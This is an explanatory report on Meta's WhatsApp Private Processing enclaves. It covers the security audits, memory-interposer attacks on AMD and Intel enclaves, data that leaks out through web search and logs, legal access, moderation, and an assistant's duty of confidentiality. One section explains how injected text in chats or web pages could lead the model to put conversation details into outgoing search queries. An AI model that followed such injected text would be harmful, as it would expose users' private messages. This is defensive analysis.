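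Google makes its own AI chips but still depends on AMD. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that Google had paired its first confidential AI chip with AMD processors. A serious flaw in AMD's enclave technology could therefore affect both Google and Meta, however carefully each wrote its own software.

| | Meta's Private Processing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
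|---|---|---|---|
| Published software | Binaries, for eligible researchers | Binaries for anyone, and source code for some components | A public record of the server software |
| Log | Simple log, signed by Cloudflare | Tamper-proof log, maintained by Apple | Tamper-proof record, since September 2026 |
| Research tools | Binaries to run in near-production conditions | A public kit for running the server software on a Mac | A technical brief, with an invitation to review the design |
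| Outside reviews | NCC Group and Trail of Bits | Early access for auditors in 2024; later, an examination of how Apple sets up its servers | NCC Group in 2025; audit results published in 2026 |
| Main chip companies to trust | AMD and NVIDIA | Apple; for some requests Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google and AMD |

The table includes an examination of Apple's servers that Apple commissioned. It covers whether the company's controls worked over a period of time. An audit like this can look at things that aren't in any binary, such as who may install a server. But the company chooses the auditor and the scope, and readers can't repeat the work.

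Confer, a private AI chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, comes closest to letting outsiders check its enclave software. Confer says it publishes the source code, uses reproducible builds and records each release in a public log. A researcher can therefore read the code, compile it and compare the fingerprint with the one the enclave reports, without asking Confer for permission or special tools. They still have to trust the companies that make the chips. Confer shows that reproducible builds are possible for a private chatbot, but it doesn't show how much work they would take at Meta, because Confer is a much smaller service than WhatsApp and has less old software.

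### Who checks the app?

All of this relies on WhatsApp doing its checks honestly, but the material Meta opens to researchers covers the servers, not the app.

Apple has published the source code that its devices use to check the servers. Researchers can look for mistakes in the procedure, but they still can't easily prove that a particular iPhone runs that code. Signal goes further with its Android app by publishing both the source code and instructions for rebuilding the app, so people can compare the result with the copy on their phones.

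Outsiders don't need Meta's permission to examine WhatsApp, because they can install a copy, take it apart and watch how it behaves on a phone they control. Trail of Bits examined the phone's checks as well as the servers, and Meta changed some of those checks as a result. But WhatsApp updates its app frequently, so an audit from 2025 doesn't cover the version Carol installed this morning.

A dishonest app would also be a much bigger problem than a dishonest enclave. The enclave receives the forty messages Carol wants summarised, while WhatsApp on her phone can read every message in all her chats. If Meta wanted to spy on its users, it could do so through the app without tampering with Private Processing. The best protection against a dishonest app is that Meta would have to put the evidence on people's phones, where any researcher could find it. The enclave's software runs only in Meta's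 data centres, so outsiders depend on Meta for a copy.

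## What weaknesses have audits and researchers found?

In early 2025, before WhatsApp launched message summaries, Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to look for flaws in Private Processing. Both could read its source code, which gave them much better access than ordinary researchers get. Together they reported 49 flaws, with some overlap, and Meta fixed most of them.

### The Trail of Bits audit

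In February 2025, six consultants spent a combined twelve weeks reviewing the system's design and code and testing enclaves on Meta's internal network. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with access to the servers, which is sensible for a system meant to keep Meta out.

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) list 28 issues in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*. They rated eight as high severity, four as medium and four as low. The other twelve were rated informational, meaning they pose no immediate risk. By August 2025, Meta had fixed 16 issues, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read users' data while the servers processed it, or that the servers kept it afterwards.

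The auditors didn't attempt physical tampering or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log or the chip makers' firmware. They also excluded scenarios in which Meta colluded with Fastly or Cloudflare. After Meta made its changes, the firm spent another five days checking each one, but didn't re-examine the whole system.

In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This is a little generous, because the full report lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly fixed. One was that Carol's phone couldn't tell Meta's chips from AMD chips that anyone could buy. The other was the lack of reproducible builds. At the time of the review, one Meta engineer could have slipped a malicious change into the enclave's software, and even colleagues would have been unlikely to find it. Meta has since tightened its control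 over what goes into each build.

### Four flaws in the enclave's defences

An enclave needs some settings from the machine it runs on, such as network addresses. Meta's enclave loaded these after the chip had taken the software's fingerprint, so the fingerprint didn't cover them. Someone at Meta with access to the machine could have used the settings to run unapproved code inside the enclave and copy Bob's message about his scan. Carol's phone would have received the right fingerprint and sent the messages anyway. The attack would have broken Meta's promise that tampering will either stop the phone from sending data or become publicly visible. The enclave now accepts only a fixed list of settings, with short values that contain only harmless characters.

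The fingerprint also left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. The hypervisor, the program that controls the virtual machines, supplies these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have described a device that didn't exist and used it to reach protected memory, including messages and encryption keys. That would have broken the promise of confidential processing that no other system can access data while the enclave is working on it. Meta replaced the program that starts the virtual machine with one that compares the tables with an expected fingerprint, which is part of the enclave's measurement.

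Meta promised that Carol's phone would also reject chips whose firmware has known flaws. But the phone relied on the firmware version stated in the chip's own report. Compromised firmware could have given a false version, and the phone would have trusted the chip. AMD signs a certificate for each version, which the firmware can't alter, and the phone now checks that the reported version matches the one in the certificate.

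Finally, an attestation could be reused for any number of connections. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and secret key and kept posing as that enclave from an ordinary computer. This would have broken the promise that WhatsApp sends messages only to a genuine enclave. The attacker would also have needed only one break-in, which is usually far easier than breaking in for every connection. Attestations now include a random number from the phone, so an old one no longer works.

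Hess and colleagues also found that the phone didn't check whether log entries had expired, or whether Meta had logged the software for this particular service. So when the audit began, at least four of the seven checks the phone now makes before sending a message were missing or faulty.

Telling Meta's chips from other people's is a harder problem. Meta now records each machine's hardware identity when the machine first joins the system, so it can detect later changes. It also publishes these identities, but outsiders can't confirm that a chip on the list was intact when Meta added it. Meta says a future design will let outsiders verify the machines cryptographically.

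### What Meta chose not to fix

The eight issues that Meta did not fix are all low-severity or informational, and it gave a reason for each. Several concern what someone might infer from logs, timing or the length of an answer. Meta mostly replied that such attacks would be difficult or reveal little, and that it would keep reviewing the risk.

The connection to the enclave didn't use encryption designed to resist quantum computers, so someone who recorded Carol's traffic in 2025 might be able to read it years later. Meta said it was working on adding it, and that the attack was unlikely because its routing hides who sent each request. That routing helps against someone recording traffic inside Meta's network, but does little against someone recording at Carol's end, where the traffic is obviously hers.

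Another unfixed issue affects the secret prompts. The logged fingerprint covered the contents of the prompt files but not their names. Someone at Meta could have renamed the files so that the enclave used the prompt for short chats on long ones, without changing the fingerprint. Meta replied that these files can't introduce unapproved code and that its internal controls make the attack harder. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders still couldn't confirm from the log which prompt the enclave was using for which job.

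### The NCC Group audit

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the summary service in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as Trail of Bits. Its specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mostly read source code, and did some testing on development versions. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, none high-risk.

| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
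|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 weeks of consultants' time, plus five days checking fixes | 115 person-days |
| Findings | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| Outcome | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 left | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risks accepted |
| Main things not covered | Physical tampering; Fastly's and Cloudflare's systems; chip firmware | Other companies' services and procedures; supply-chain attacks in any depth |

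Meta fixed all three medium-risk findings. It had been supplying the keys that phones use to encrypt requests to its gateway, so it could have given Carol a unique key and used it to recognise her requests. That would have broken the promise that nobody can single out one user. Phones now get these keys from Fastly.

An attacker could also have kept using an old version of the enclave's software indefinitely, even after researchers had found a serious flaw in it. This would have undermined the promise that phones refuse unsafe software. The fix was an expiry date, which NCC Group found in April 2025 was set at 90 days for every kind of item, but Trail of Bits' report gives three weeks for the enclave's base image.

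The remaining medium-risk finding was that the host machine could give the enclave extra network connections, and data might have left through them. This could have broken Meta's promise that nobody can take users' data out for another purpose. The enclave no longer creates such connections.

The two firms disagreed about the severity of some flaws they both found. NCC Group rated the unmeasured settings as low-risk because it was mainly concerned that someone could change network addresses unnoticed. Trail of Bits realised that the same settings could let unapproved code into the enclave and rated the issue high. NCC Group also rated the unchecked firmware version as low-risk, while Trail of Bits gave it high severity. That difference may be partly due to scoring, since NCC Group combines severity and difficulty in one score and Trail of Bits rates them separately. NCC Group's lower ratings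 don't mean that it examined a safer system. A second audit is useful because one firm can find a flaw, as NCC Group did with the settings, and still miss the worst thing an attacker could do with it.

Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the software kept users' data private and that Meta had reached "the leading edge of what is currently possible". They also wrote that several protections against Meta itself depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's enclave technology, which is fairly new and has an imperfect record. Users must also trust Fastly and Cloudflare not to help Meta cheat. Those companies have contracts with Meta but none with WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately rely on the companies' wish to protect their reputations.

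NCC Group considered hardware attacks improbable, assuming the system verifies that each machine belongs to Meta. The only finding Meta hadn't fixed concerned that check, although publishing the machines' identities partly addresses it. The system NCC Group reviewed ran each model on a single graphics chip, and the firm warned that a version using several might be more exposed. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025; October 2026 edition) confirms that some uses need several.

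### Attacks on the hardware

Neither firm tried tampering with a server. Academic researchers tampered with test machines unconnected to WhatsApp and published three attacks in autumn 2025. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between a computer's memory and the rest of the machine.

Two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, together broke Intel's SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind Private Processing, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. They worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published on 28 October 2025, later extended this kind of attack to the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

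TEE.fail was possible because of the way the chips encrypt memory. The value in memory is, roughly,

c = E(k, a, m)

where E is the encryption method, k the secret key, a the location in memory and m the data. Nothing in this formula changes over time, so the same data in the same place always gives the same c. Someone watching the memory can't read it directly, but they can tell when a value repeats. If a location holds one of only a few possible values, they may eventually work out which is which. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) compares this to building a dictionary. Mixing in a number that changes with every write would prevent it, but the chip would have to keep track of those numbers, which would take up memory and time.

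According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker has to fit the device by hand and must also have taken over the operating system's kernel. The attack therefore can't be done over the internet. Someone who already has that access needs less than $1,000 of equipment, and published estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes to about fifteen.

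On Intel's machines, the researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for software that isn't in an enclave. NVIDIA's graphics chips were affected too, because they rely on the processor's enclave. The researchers said attackers could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

SecurityWeek reported that the attack also worked on AMD's SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding, a newer protection, switched on. Trail of Bits had wanted WhatsApp to require this as one of its protections. Ciphertext Hiding is still worth having because it stops software on the host machine from seeing the encrypted contents of memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory itself.

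AMD and Intel both replied that their enclaves aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirmed that the researchers succeeded and said it plans no mitigations. Intel listed the affected processors, from its fourth-generation Xeon to the Xeon 6, and kept to its earlier position. A software update couldn't fix the memory encryption, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

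Wombatech (2025) says the three attacks raise new questions about how secure these enclaves are, and criticises the companies that use them for exaggerated promises. Two changes Meta had already made after the Trail of Bits audit should help WhatsApp. Publishing the machines' identities makes it harder to pass off a chip attacked at home as one of Meta's, and the random number in each attestation stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation. Neither measure helps if the attacker is in Meta's data centre with a machine that is already on the published list.

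In October 2026, a year after TEE.fail, Meta was still using AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. Apple's newer servers in Google's data centres may have a related problem. Apple wants two independent vendors to vouch for the most sensitive parts, but these servers use Intel's and NVIDIA's protections, and TEE.fail showed that breaking Intel's can also defeat NVIDIA's. The two wouldn't be independent against this attack, so much would depend on Google's own security chip and Apple's record of the hardware.

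### Is the problem the software or the building?

Trail of Bits judged that the issues it found "weren't fundamental flaws in the TEE model" and came from the way Meta had built and deployed the system. Meta fixed all four flaws described above by changing software, without needing a new kind of chip, which supports this judgment. The firm expects other companies to make similar mistakes, and thinks developers would find many of them by deliberately testing their systems with bad data. Meta could also introduce new mistakes, since it changes the software often. Neither audit covers Side Chat, which WhatsApp began testing more than a year later.

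But this judgement covers only the issues the consultants found, and they didn't look for physical ones. Their threat model included a Meta engineer with lasting access to the servers, but excluded specialised hardware tampering by that engineer. An appendix to the report warns that AMD's design doesn't protect against all such tampering.

The Ethereum post describes physical control as a lasting weakness. It is mainly about networks where strangers host the enclaves, an especially bad case because the host may be the attacker. Meta's enclave is supposed to keep messages private from Meta, so for this purpose Meta is in the same position as those strangers, even though its data centres have guards and it has a reputation to lose.

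This is why the chip makers' answer is less satisfactory for WhatsApp than for most of their customers. A bank that runs enclaves on its own servers to keep out hackers can control who enters the server room, but Carol can't control who enters Meta's. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, one of Meta's goals was to keep user data inaccessible even to people with "physical access to the systems". AMD doesn't promise that much for its chips, so Meta also has to rely on locks, guards and rules for its staff.

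The weakness probably doesn't let Meta secretly read everyone's requests, because that would require tampering with many machines and many employees keeping quiet about it. It is harder to rule out a few insiders reading whatever requests pass through one machine.

Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures with numbered, tamper-evident seals, and switches that destroy the keys by cutting the power when someone opens the case. They also want outside firms to inspect new hardware and verify the seals. This would give users better assurance than Meta's word, but much weaker assurance than they have for the software, because Carol's phone can check the enclave's software on every connection, while an inspector can check the seals only during a visit.

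## What information can still leave the enclave, and who can demand it?

Some information leaves the enclave even when the system works as Meta intends. Most of it is technical, such as the temperature of the graphics chips. The exception is web search, which can send part of a conversation to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form.

### Web search

A model in Private Processing can search the web for information too recent to be in its training data, such as last night's football score. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the model writes a query in the enclave from the user's prompt and "relevant conversation context". The enclave sends this query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to an outside search company. The results return to the enclave, where the model uses them in its answer.

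The model can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. It can therefore send out at most 500 characters, or about 80 words, per prompt. That is too short for a whole conversation but long enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. The limit resets with each prompt, so over ten prompts the model could send out 5,000 characters.

Meta says it doesn't link queries to the identity of the person asking, and that it has built the model and its instructions to put as little as possible into each query. Researchers can look for a 100-character limit in the enclave's software. It is harder for them to check whether a query contains only what it needs, because that depends on the model and its instructions, which Meta keeps private. Users like Carol can see the exact search terms for each answer in the app and in a report they can export, but only after the query has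 been sent.

According to WABetaInfo, web search was on by default when WhatsApp began testing Side Chat in June 2026, and users could turn it off in the settings. The white paper describes search as optional but doesn't give the default. The exportable report has a field for the user's web search "consent state". This may mean that WhatsApp now asks for permission, or the field may just record whether the setting is on.

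### A question about Bob's illness

Suppose Bob Okafor, a teacher in Harrogate, has told the group that his doctors suspect lymphoma and that he is having a PET scan on Friday. (These details and the queries below are invented.) Carol opens Side Chat and asks, "What's Bob having done on Friday, and how worried should we be?" Her question contains almost no information about his illness, so the model has to get the details from Bob's messages.

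A model that leaves out personal details might search for "what to expect after a PET scan". Meta and the search company would learn only that somebody is curious about a common scan. If the model included those details, it might instead search for "Bob Okafor Harrogate teacher lymphoma PET scan Friday survival rate". That query is 67 characters long, well within the limit, and both companies would learn from it who is ill, what his doctors suspect and when he is having the scan.

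Neither query includes Carol's name or account. Meta designed this safeguard for people asking about themselves, but with the careful query it also protects Bob a little, because anyone who knew that Carol had asked might work out which of her friends was ill. It doesn't protect him with the careless query, because his name is in the text.

A query can also identify someone without naming them. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of the users' names. New York Times reporters traced one number to Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, who had searched for local services and for people with her surname. She said she often looked up illnesses for her friends. AOL had grouped three months of searches under each number, which made her much easier to identify than she would be from one of Meta's unlinked queries. But even a single query could identify Bob if it mentioned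 his town, his job and a rare disease.

Meta (2026) promised that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations" when it announced Incognito Chat, which runs on the same system as Side Chat. But with web search on, Meta can read whatever part of the conversation the model puts in a query. Even the careful query is a problem under the strict definition of end-to-end encryption, because the model derived the words "PET scan" from Bob's message.

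Carol can avoid this by turning web search off. Meta could also show her each query before sending it, or have the model write queries from her question alone. Checking each query would slow her down, and using only her question would make searches less useful, since she would have to type "PET scan" herself. But either way, she would decide what to share about Bob.

The legal scholars Christakis and Swire (2026) argue in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that Meta can't use these chats for ads because it can't read them. They add in a footnote that this assumes no information about the text leaves the enclave for anyone who would use it for ads, and that they believe Meta blocks this. But web search queries do reach Meta's ordinary servers, and the white paper gives no time limit for keeping them and doesn't rule out other uses. A query without a link to Carol's account would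 be of little use for choosing her ads, so their conclusion may well be right, but it depends on Meta's policy as well as the enclave.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of text to make an AI model follow instructions that its user didn't give. Models receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, and they can confuse the two. In a group chat, the injected text might come from another member's message, a forwarded article or, if web search is on, a web page.

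Meta acknowledges in its white paper that prompt injection could, in some uses, let an attacker extract someone's messages. It argues that an attack would expose nothing to outside parties because features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else". But the paper also describes web search, which sends text based on the conversation to an outside company.

Meta's reply works for a summary that goes only to Carol's phone, but not for Side Chat with web search on, because the model can then send text out. Meta seems to recognise this elsewhere in the white paper, where it gives prompt injection as one reason for allowing only five queries per prompt. The broad statement may be left over from before Meta added search.

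This doesn't mean that anyone has stolen messages this way, or that it would be easy. The query goes to Meta and the search company, so whoever wrote the malicious text would still need some way to see it. Carol might also notice strange search terms next to her answer. More likely, the model would include unnecessary details about Bob in a query, giving both companies information they shouldn't have. Turning off web search closes this route, although malicious text could still distort the answer Carol reads.

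### Logs, counters and addresses

Since Meta's engineers can't log in to a working enclave, the software sends out a limited set of records to show them when a server is failing.

Until an enclave creates the keys for its first connection, it can export its logs freely, since no user has sent it anything yet. After that, a line of text can leave only if it matches a list of approved patterns. The list is part of the software that Carol's phone checks, so Meta can't loosen it without changing the fingerprint. Allowing only approved patterns is safer than trying to recognise and remove private text, because the filter blocks anything its developers didn't expect. They can still make mistakes, for example by approving a pattern that allows any text after the word "error".

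Error reports can include the data a program was handling when it failed. Meta says the software removes sensitive details from these reports, and that crash reports leave out parts of memory the software can't identify.

The enclave exports counters, such as the number of requests or errors, without filtering them, because Meta considers plain numbers safe. That is reasonable for a busy server, but a count can reveal something about individuals when it covers very few people. If a server handled one request in a minute and a counter for refusals went up by one, Meta would know that the assistant had refused that request. Meta doesn't publish a list of its counters, so it is unclear whether it has one for refusals. Meta says the engineers responsible review every counter they export. It also exports the machine's total processor and memory use, but not figures for individual programs, and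 limits how often it measures them.

When a feature bypasses Fastly's relay, Meta may also see the user's IP address. The address doesn't reveal what Carol asked, but the time of her connection might help link her to a web search. If her phone contacted a server and a query left that server two seconds later, Meta could guess that the query was hers. The guess would probably be wrong if a hundred people were using the server at that moment, but it might be right at four in the morning, when few people are. Meta says it doesn't associate searches with users, but this is a promise about how it uses the data and doesn't rule out that someone could make the connection.

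### Who can demand a chat?

Police with a warrant, or a party to a lawsuit, can often make a company hand over what it has stored, which can be a lot for an ordinary chatbot. Even ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days, according to Christakis and Swire. A court can order OpenAI to produce them during that time.

A court can also make a company keep chats it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but the court upheld the order in June.

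OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended in late September 2025, and it went back to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the conversations it had already saved under the order. These could include a chat about a friend's illness that the user had deleted, even though the dispute was over newspaper articles. The court later required OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

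Private Processing puts Meta in a similar position. Christakis and Swire point out that nobody can compel a company to produce something that "does not exist on its servers". If a court demanded last month's Side Chats, Meta would have no conversations to hand over.

A court might instead order Meta to start saving them, which would require new software for the enclave. It is unclear whether courts can demand this. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the matter. If Meta had to change the enclave, it would also have to log the new version's fingerprint, which would give researchers a chance to discover the change.

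Meta could save search queries much more easily. They pass through its ordinary servers, so it could start keeping them, by choice or under a court order, without changing anything Carol's phone checks. The search company could keep them too. American police have used keyword warrants to make Google identify people who searched for particular terms. A similar demand to Meta might not identify Carol, but police could search any stored queries for Bob's name.

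The table shows what each party might have to hand over after Carol uses an assistant in the group.

| Who receives the demand | What they might have | What they shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Carol, Bob or another member | The messages on their phone, and any Private Processing report they have saved | Other members' private questions to the assistant |
| Meta, after an @Meta AI mention | The question, the answer and anything a member shared | Messages nobody shared |
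| Meta, after a Private Processing request | Filtered logs, counters and some IP addresses; search queries, if it keeps them | The full messages and the answer |
| The search company | Search queries, if it keeps them | The identity of the person who asked |
| Fastly | IP addresses and connection times, if it keeps them | The messages, queries and answer |

Carol's and Bob's phones are usually the best place to get the group's messages. Private Processing only avoids creating another copy that someone could demand from Meta. It doesn't make the messages any harder to get from the phones.

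### Harm that nobody can review

Companies that run ordinary chatbots use software and human reviewers to look for dangerous conversations, and sometimes report a user to the police. They can't do this if they can't read the conversations. People began to argue about this as soon as Meta launched Incognito Chat.

Will Cathcart, then head of WhatsApp, defended the feature by pointing to the personal questions people ask. He said in KSL's *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* that it doesn't always feel as though people should have to share the information behind those questions with an AI company. This is a good argument, because someone worried about a symptom or a debt may not ask at all if a stranger could read the question.

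Social Media Today called the launch reckless because people might ask for help making a bomb or laundering money, or get bad medical advice that nobody would check. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, said questions to an AI should stay private but worried about accountability for its answers. He told the BBC's *WhatsApp launches totally private 'incognito' conversations with its AI chatbot* that users were placing a lot of trust in the AI not to mislead them. Neither Meta nor the family could recover a chat that contributed to someone's death. Families have brought wrongful-death lawsuits against other chatbot companies, and in such cases the conversation may be the main evidence.

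Some moderation can happen without Meta reading anything. Christakis and Swire describe two kinds of check inside the enclave. The model can refuse a dangerous request because its developers trained it to, and separate classifiers can block a request or an answer that the model would have allowed. Either way, the user gets an encrypted refusal, and Meta doesn't learn that it happened. If someone mentions suicide, the model can suggest places to get help. Cathcart told the BBC that Meta AI would err on the side of refusing requests that might be harmful or illegal.

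Christakis and Swire name particular Meta safety tools, but they cite a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model, so Meta may now use different tools. The evidence that some kind of check runs inside the enclave is stronger, because Meta's description of the exportable report mentions integrity models loaded there.

These checks work better against requests for help building a bomb than against bad advice. A classifier can block a dangerous request at once, whereas a human reviewer might see it days later. But if the classifier misses a request because it is ambiguous, or becomes harmful only over a long conversation, nobody at Meta will find out. A classifier may also fail to flag medical advice that is confidently wrong. Researchers can test the assistant with their own questions, which would reveal many of its weaknesses, but not how often it harms real users.

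Christakis and Swire also mention blocking people who repeatedly try to get around the safety rules. The enclave could do this within one conversation, because the phone resends the earlier messages each time. But the enclave keeps nothing afterwards, so it wouldn't recognise the same person in a new conversation unless the phone kept a record.

Users can report a bad answer, which sends that exchange to Meta for review. This works for people who notice a problem, but those who believe a bad answer probably won't report it. In Side Chat, an answer about Bob may make little sense without his messages, and it is unclear whether a report would include them.

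Not being able to read chats may also help Meta in court. Lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew, so a company that monitors chats carefully can create evidence against itself. Christakis and Swire expect Private Processing to reduce this risk for Meta, although plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its assistant was dangerous. They conclude that accountability has to move to the design stage, when Meta trains the model and sets the thresholds for refusals. That seems right, but outsiders would need to be able to examine those choices. Meta could at least let independent reviewers test the models and publish the results, which wouldn't require access to anyone's chats.

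Police and child-safety groups are likely to want more than this. OpenAI has referred some worrying ChatGPT users to the police, and faced criticism and lawsuits for not making a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada. Meta can't make such a referral from a chat it can't read. Christakis and Swire reply that investigators have many other sources, including location records, cloud backups and data about who contacts whom. Their reply is strong when police are investigating a person, but weaker when the question is whether the chatbot itself did harm, because location records can't show what it told someone.

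Meta's position varies across its services. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram direct messages. Meta said few people had used it, while some analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

Christakis and Swire discuss whether this is a new debate or the old one about encrypted messaging. In Incognito Chat, Meta's own product writes half the conversation, so Meta should arguably answer for it in a way it wouldn't for messages between friends. Summaries and Side Chat are different because they also process messages that people wrote to each other. If the law required Meta to be able to read requests to these features, Meta could read Bob's messages about his scan whenever Carol asked for a summary, even though Bob had never used the assistant.

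## Does an assistant keep one person's confidences from another?

An assistant could tell Alice something Dan had told it in confidence even if Private Processing worked exactly as Meta intends. The enclave is meant to keep the company from reading messages, not to control what the assistant repeats to other members of the chat.

Suppose Dan loses his job. He tells an assistant in a private chat because he wants help with his budget and isn't ready to tell his friends. A week later, Alice tags the same assistant in their group chat and asks it to plan a weekend away for the four of them.

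If Dan used Incognito Chat, the assistant should have nothing left to repeat, because the session's content disappears when he closes the app. But Google plans to add memory to its enclave system, and some personal agents already carry information from one chat to another. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. It uses one memory for all its conversations and controls only who may talk to it.

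An assistant that remembered Dan's news could tell the group he is out of work and suggest a campsite. It could suggest the campsite and say only that "money is tight for someone", but in a group of four the others would soon guess who. It could suggest the campsite without giving a reason. Or it could ignore what it knows and suggest a hotel at £400 a night, which would keep Dan's secret but not help him.

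Even the campsite with no explanation reveals a little. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 5% chance that one of her friends is short of money. The assistant always suggests a cheap trip if someone is, and does so 20% of the time otherwise. (These figures are invented.) Once she sees the cheap suggestion, she should put the chance at

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%

The chance has roughly quadrupled, although the assistant never mentioned money. Alice probably won't do this calculation, but a friend who already suspects something might draw the same conclusion.

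### Whom does the assistant owe its silence?

Alice called the assistant in the group, so if it served only whoever had called it, it would tell her anything that helped with the planning, including what Dan had said in the private chat. Yet it seems natural that it should keep Dan's words private, since he was the one who called it in that chat.

The assistant could instead owe confidentiality to the group, and keep what the four friends say to each other among the four of them. This would protect Bob's news about his scan from outsiders, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant can tell the group what Dan said in his private chat. The group may have a good reason to want to know, because Alice loses money if she pays a deposit for four people and Dan can't afford his share.

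Another answer is that the assistant owes confidentiality to the person the information is about. That makes Dan's case easy, since he confided information about himself. But if Carol had told the assistant about Dan's job, Dan might not know that the assistant had the information.

Philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* helps with these cases. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which the sender passes it on.

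| | Dan's private chat | The assistant's reply to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information | Dan's | Dan's |
| Sender | Dan | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant | Alice, Bob and Carol |
| Kind of information | The loss of his job | The loss of his job |
| Terms | In confidence, for help with a budget | To explain a travel plan |

The recipients and the terms have changed, and Dan didn't agree to either change, so the reply would violate his privacy. By the same test, the assistant could remind the group about Bob's scan, because Bob told the whole group about it.

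The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norms. Some people would want an assistant to tell a close friend they were in trouble, and others would be horrified. Companies can also change norms by making a practice common. If everyone gets used to assistants that read group chats, Bob's objection may start to look odd. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting, such as trust between friends. That's a better test than whether people are used to it, but it still leaves a lot to argue about.

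Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 2016 article that companies that gather a lot of personal information and invite people's trust should count as *information fiduciaries*. Like doctors and lawyers, they would have to take care, keep confidences and avoid using what they know against the person who told them. These duties would fall on the company that runs the assistant, which would have to design the assistant to meet them.

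A company with these duties to Dan couldn't let its assistant announce that he had lost his job. Loyalty might even require the assistant to steer the group towards a trip he can afford. But Alice uses the assistant too, and it is in her interest to find out about Dan's money before she pays the deposit. A lawyer whose clients' interests conflict may have to stop acting for one of them, but an assistant shared by four friends wouldn't be much use to the group if it stopped acting for one of them.

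Balkin's idea also gives weaker protection to people who never used the assistant. A doctor's main duty is to the patient, even when the patient talks about a friend. If Carol asks an assistant about Bob's illness, she is the client and Bob is only the subject. Contextual integrity handles this better because it applies to the flow of Bob's information, regardless of who the customer is. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected more generally in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its shareholders profit from the use of those users' data.

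### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root rules apply in every conversation, and nobody can override them. OpenAI announced this order in September 2025 and revised the document again in August 2026.

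The order has a single level for users. Suppose Dan has told the assistant to keep his news to itself, and Alice asks why it chose the cheapest campsite. Both are speaking as users, so the order doesn't rank Dan's request above Alice's, as it would a developer's. A developer could give the assistant a higher instruction by adding a rule about private chats.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) defines Claude's *principals* as the people and companies whose instructions it should follow. They are Anthropic, operators (usually companies that build products with Claude) and users. A conversation can also include people who aren't principals, such as the other party when Claude translates for someone. Claude should still care about that person's wellbeing and be honest and considerate towards them, but it doesn't represent their interests.

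How this applies to the trip depends on Claude's role. If Claude speaks for Dan in the group as his personal agent, Dan is its principal and the others aren't. Claude can keep his secret, but it shouldn't tell Alice that his finances are fine. If all four friends share Claude as users, they are all principals, and those categories don't put Dan's wishes above Alice's. The operator could supply a rule for this too.

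The distinction also applies when Carol consults an assistant privately about Bob. Carol is the principal, and Bob is someone whose interests the assistant should consider. An assistant that did so might decline to guess whether Bob is dying, but it would presumably still help Carol decide what to bring him.

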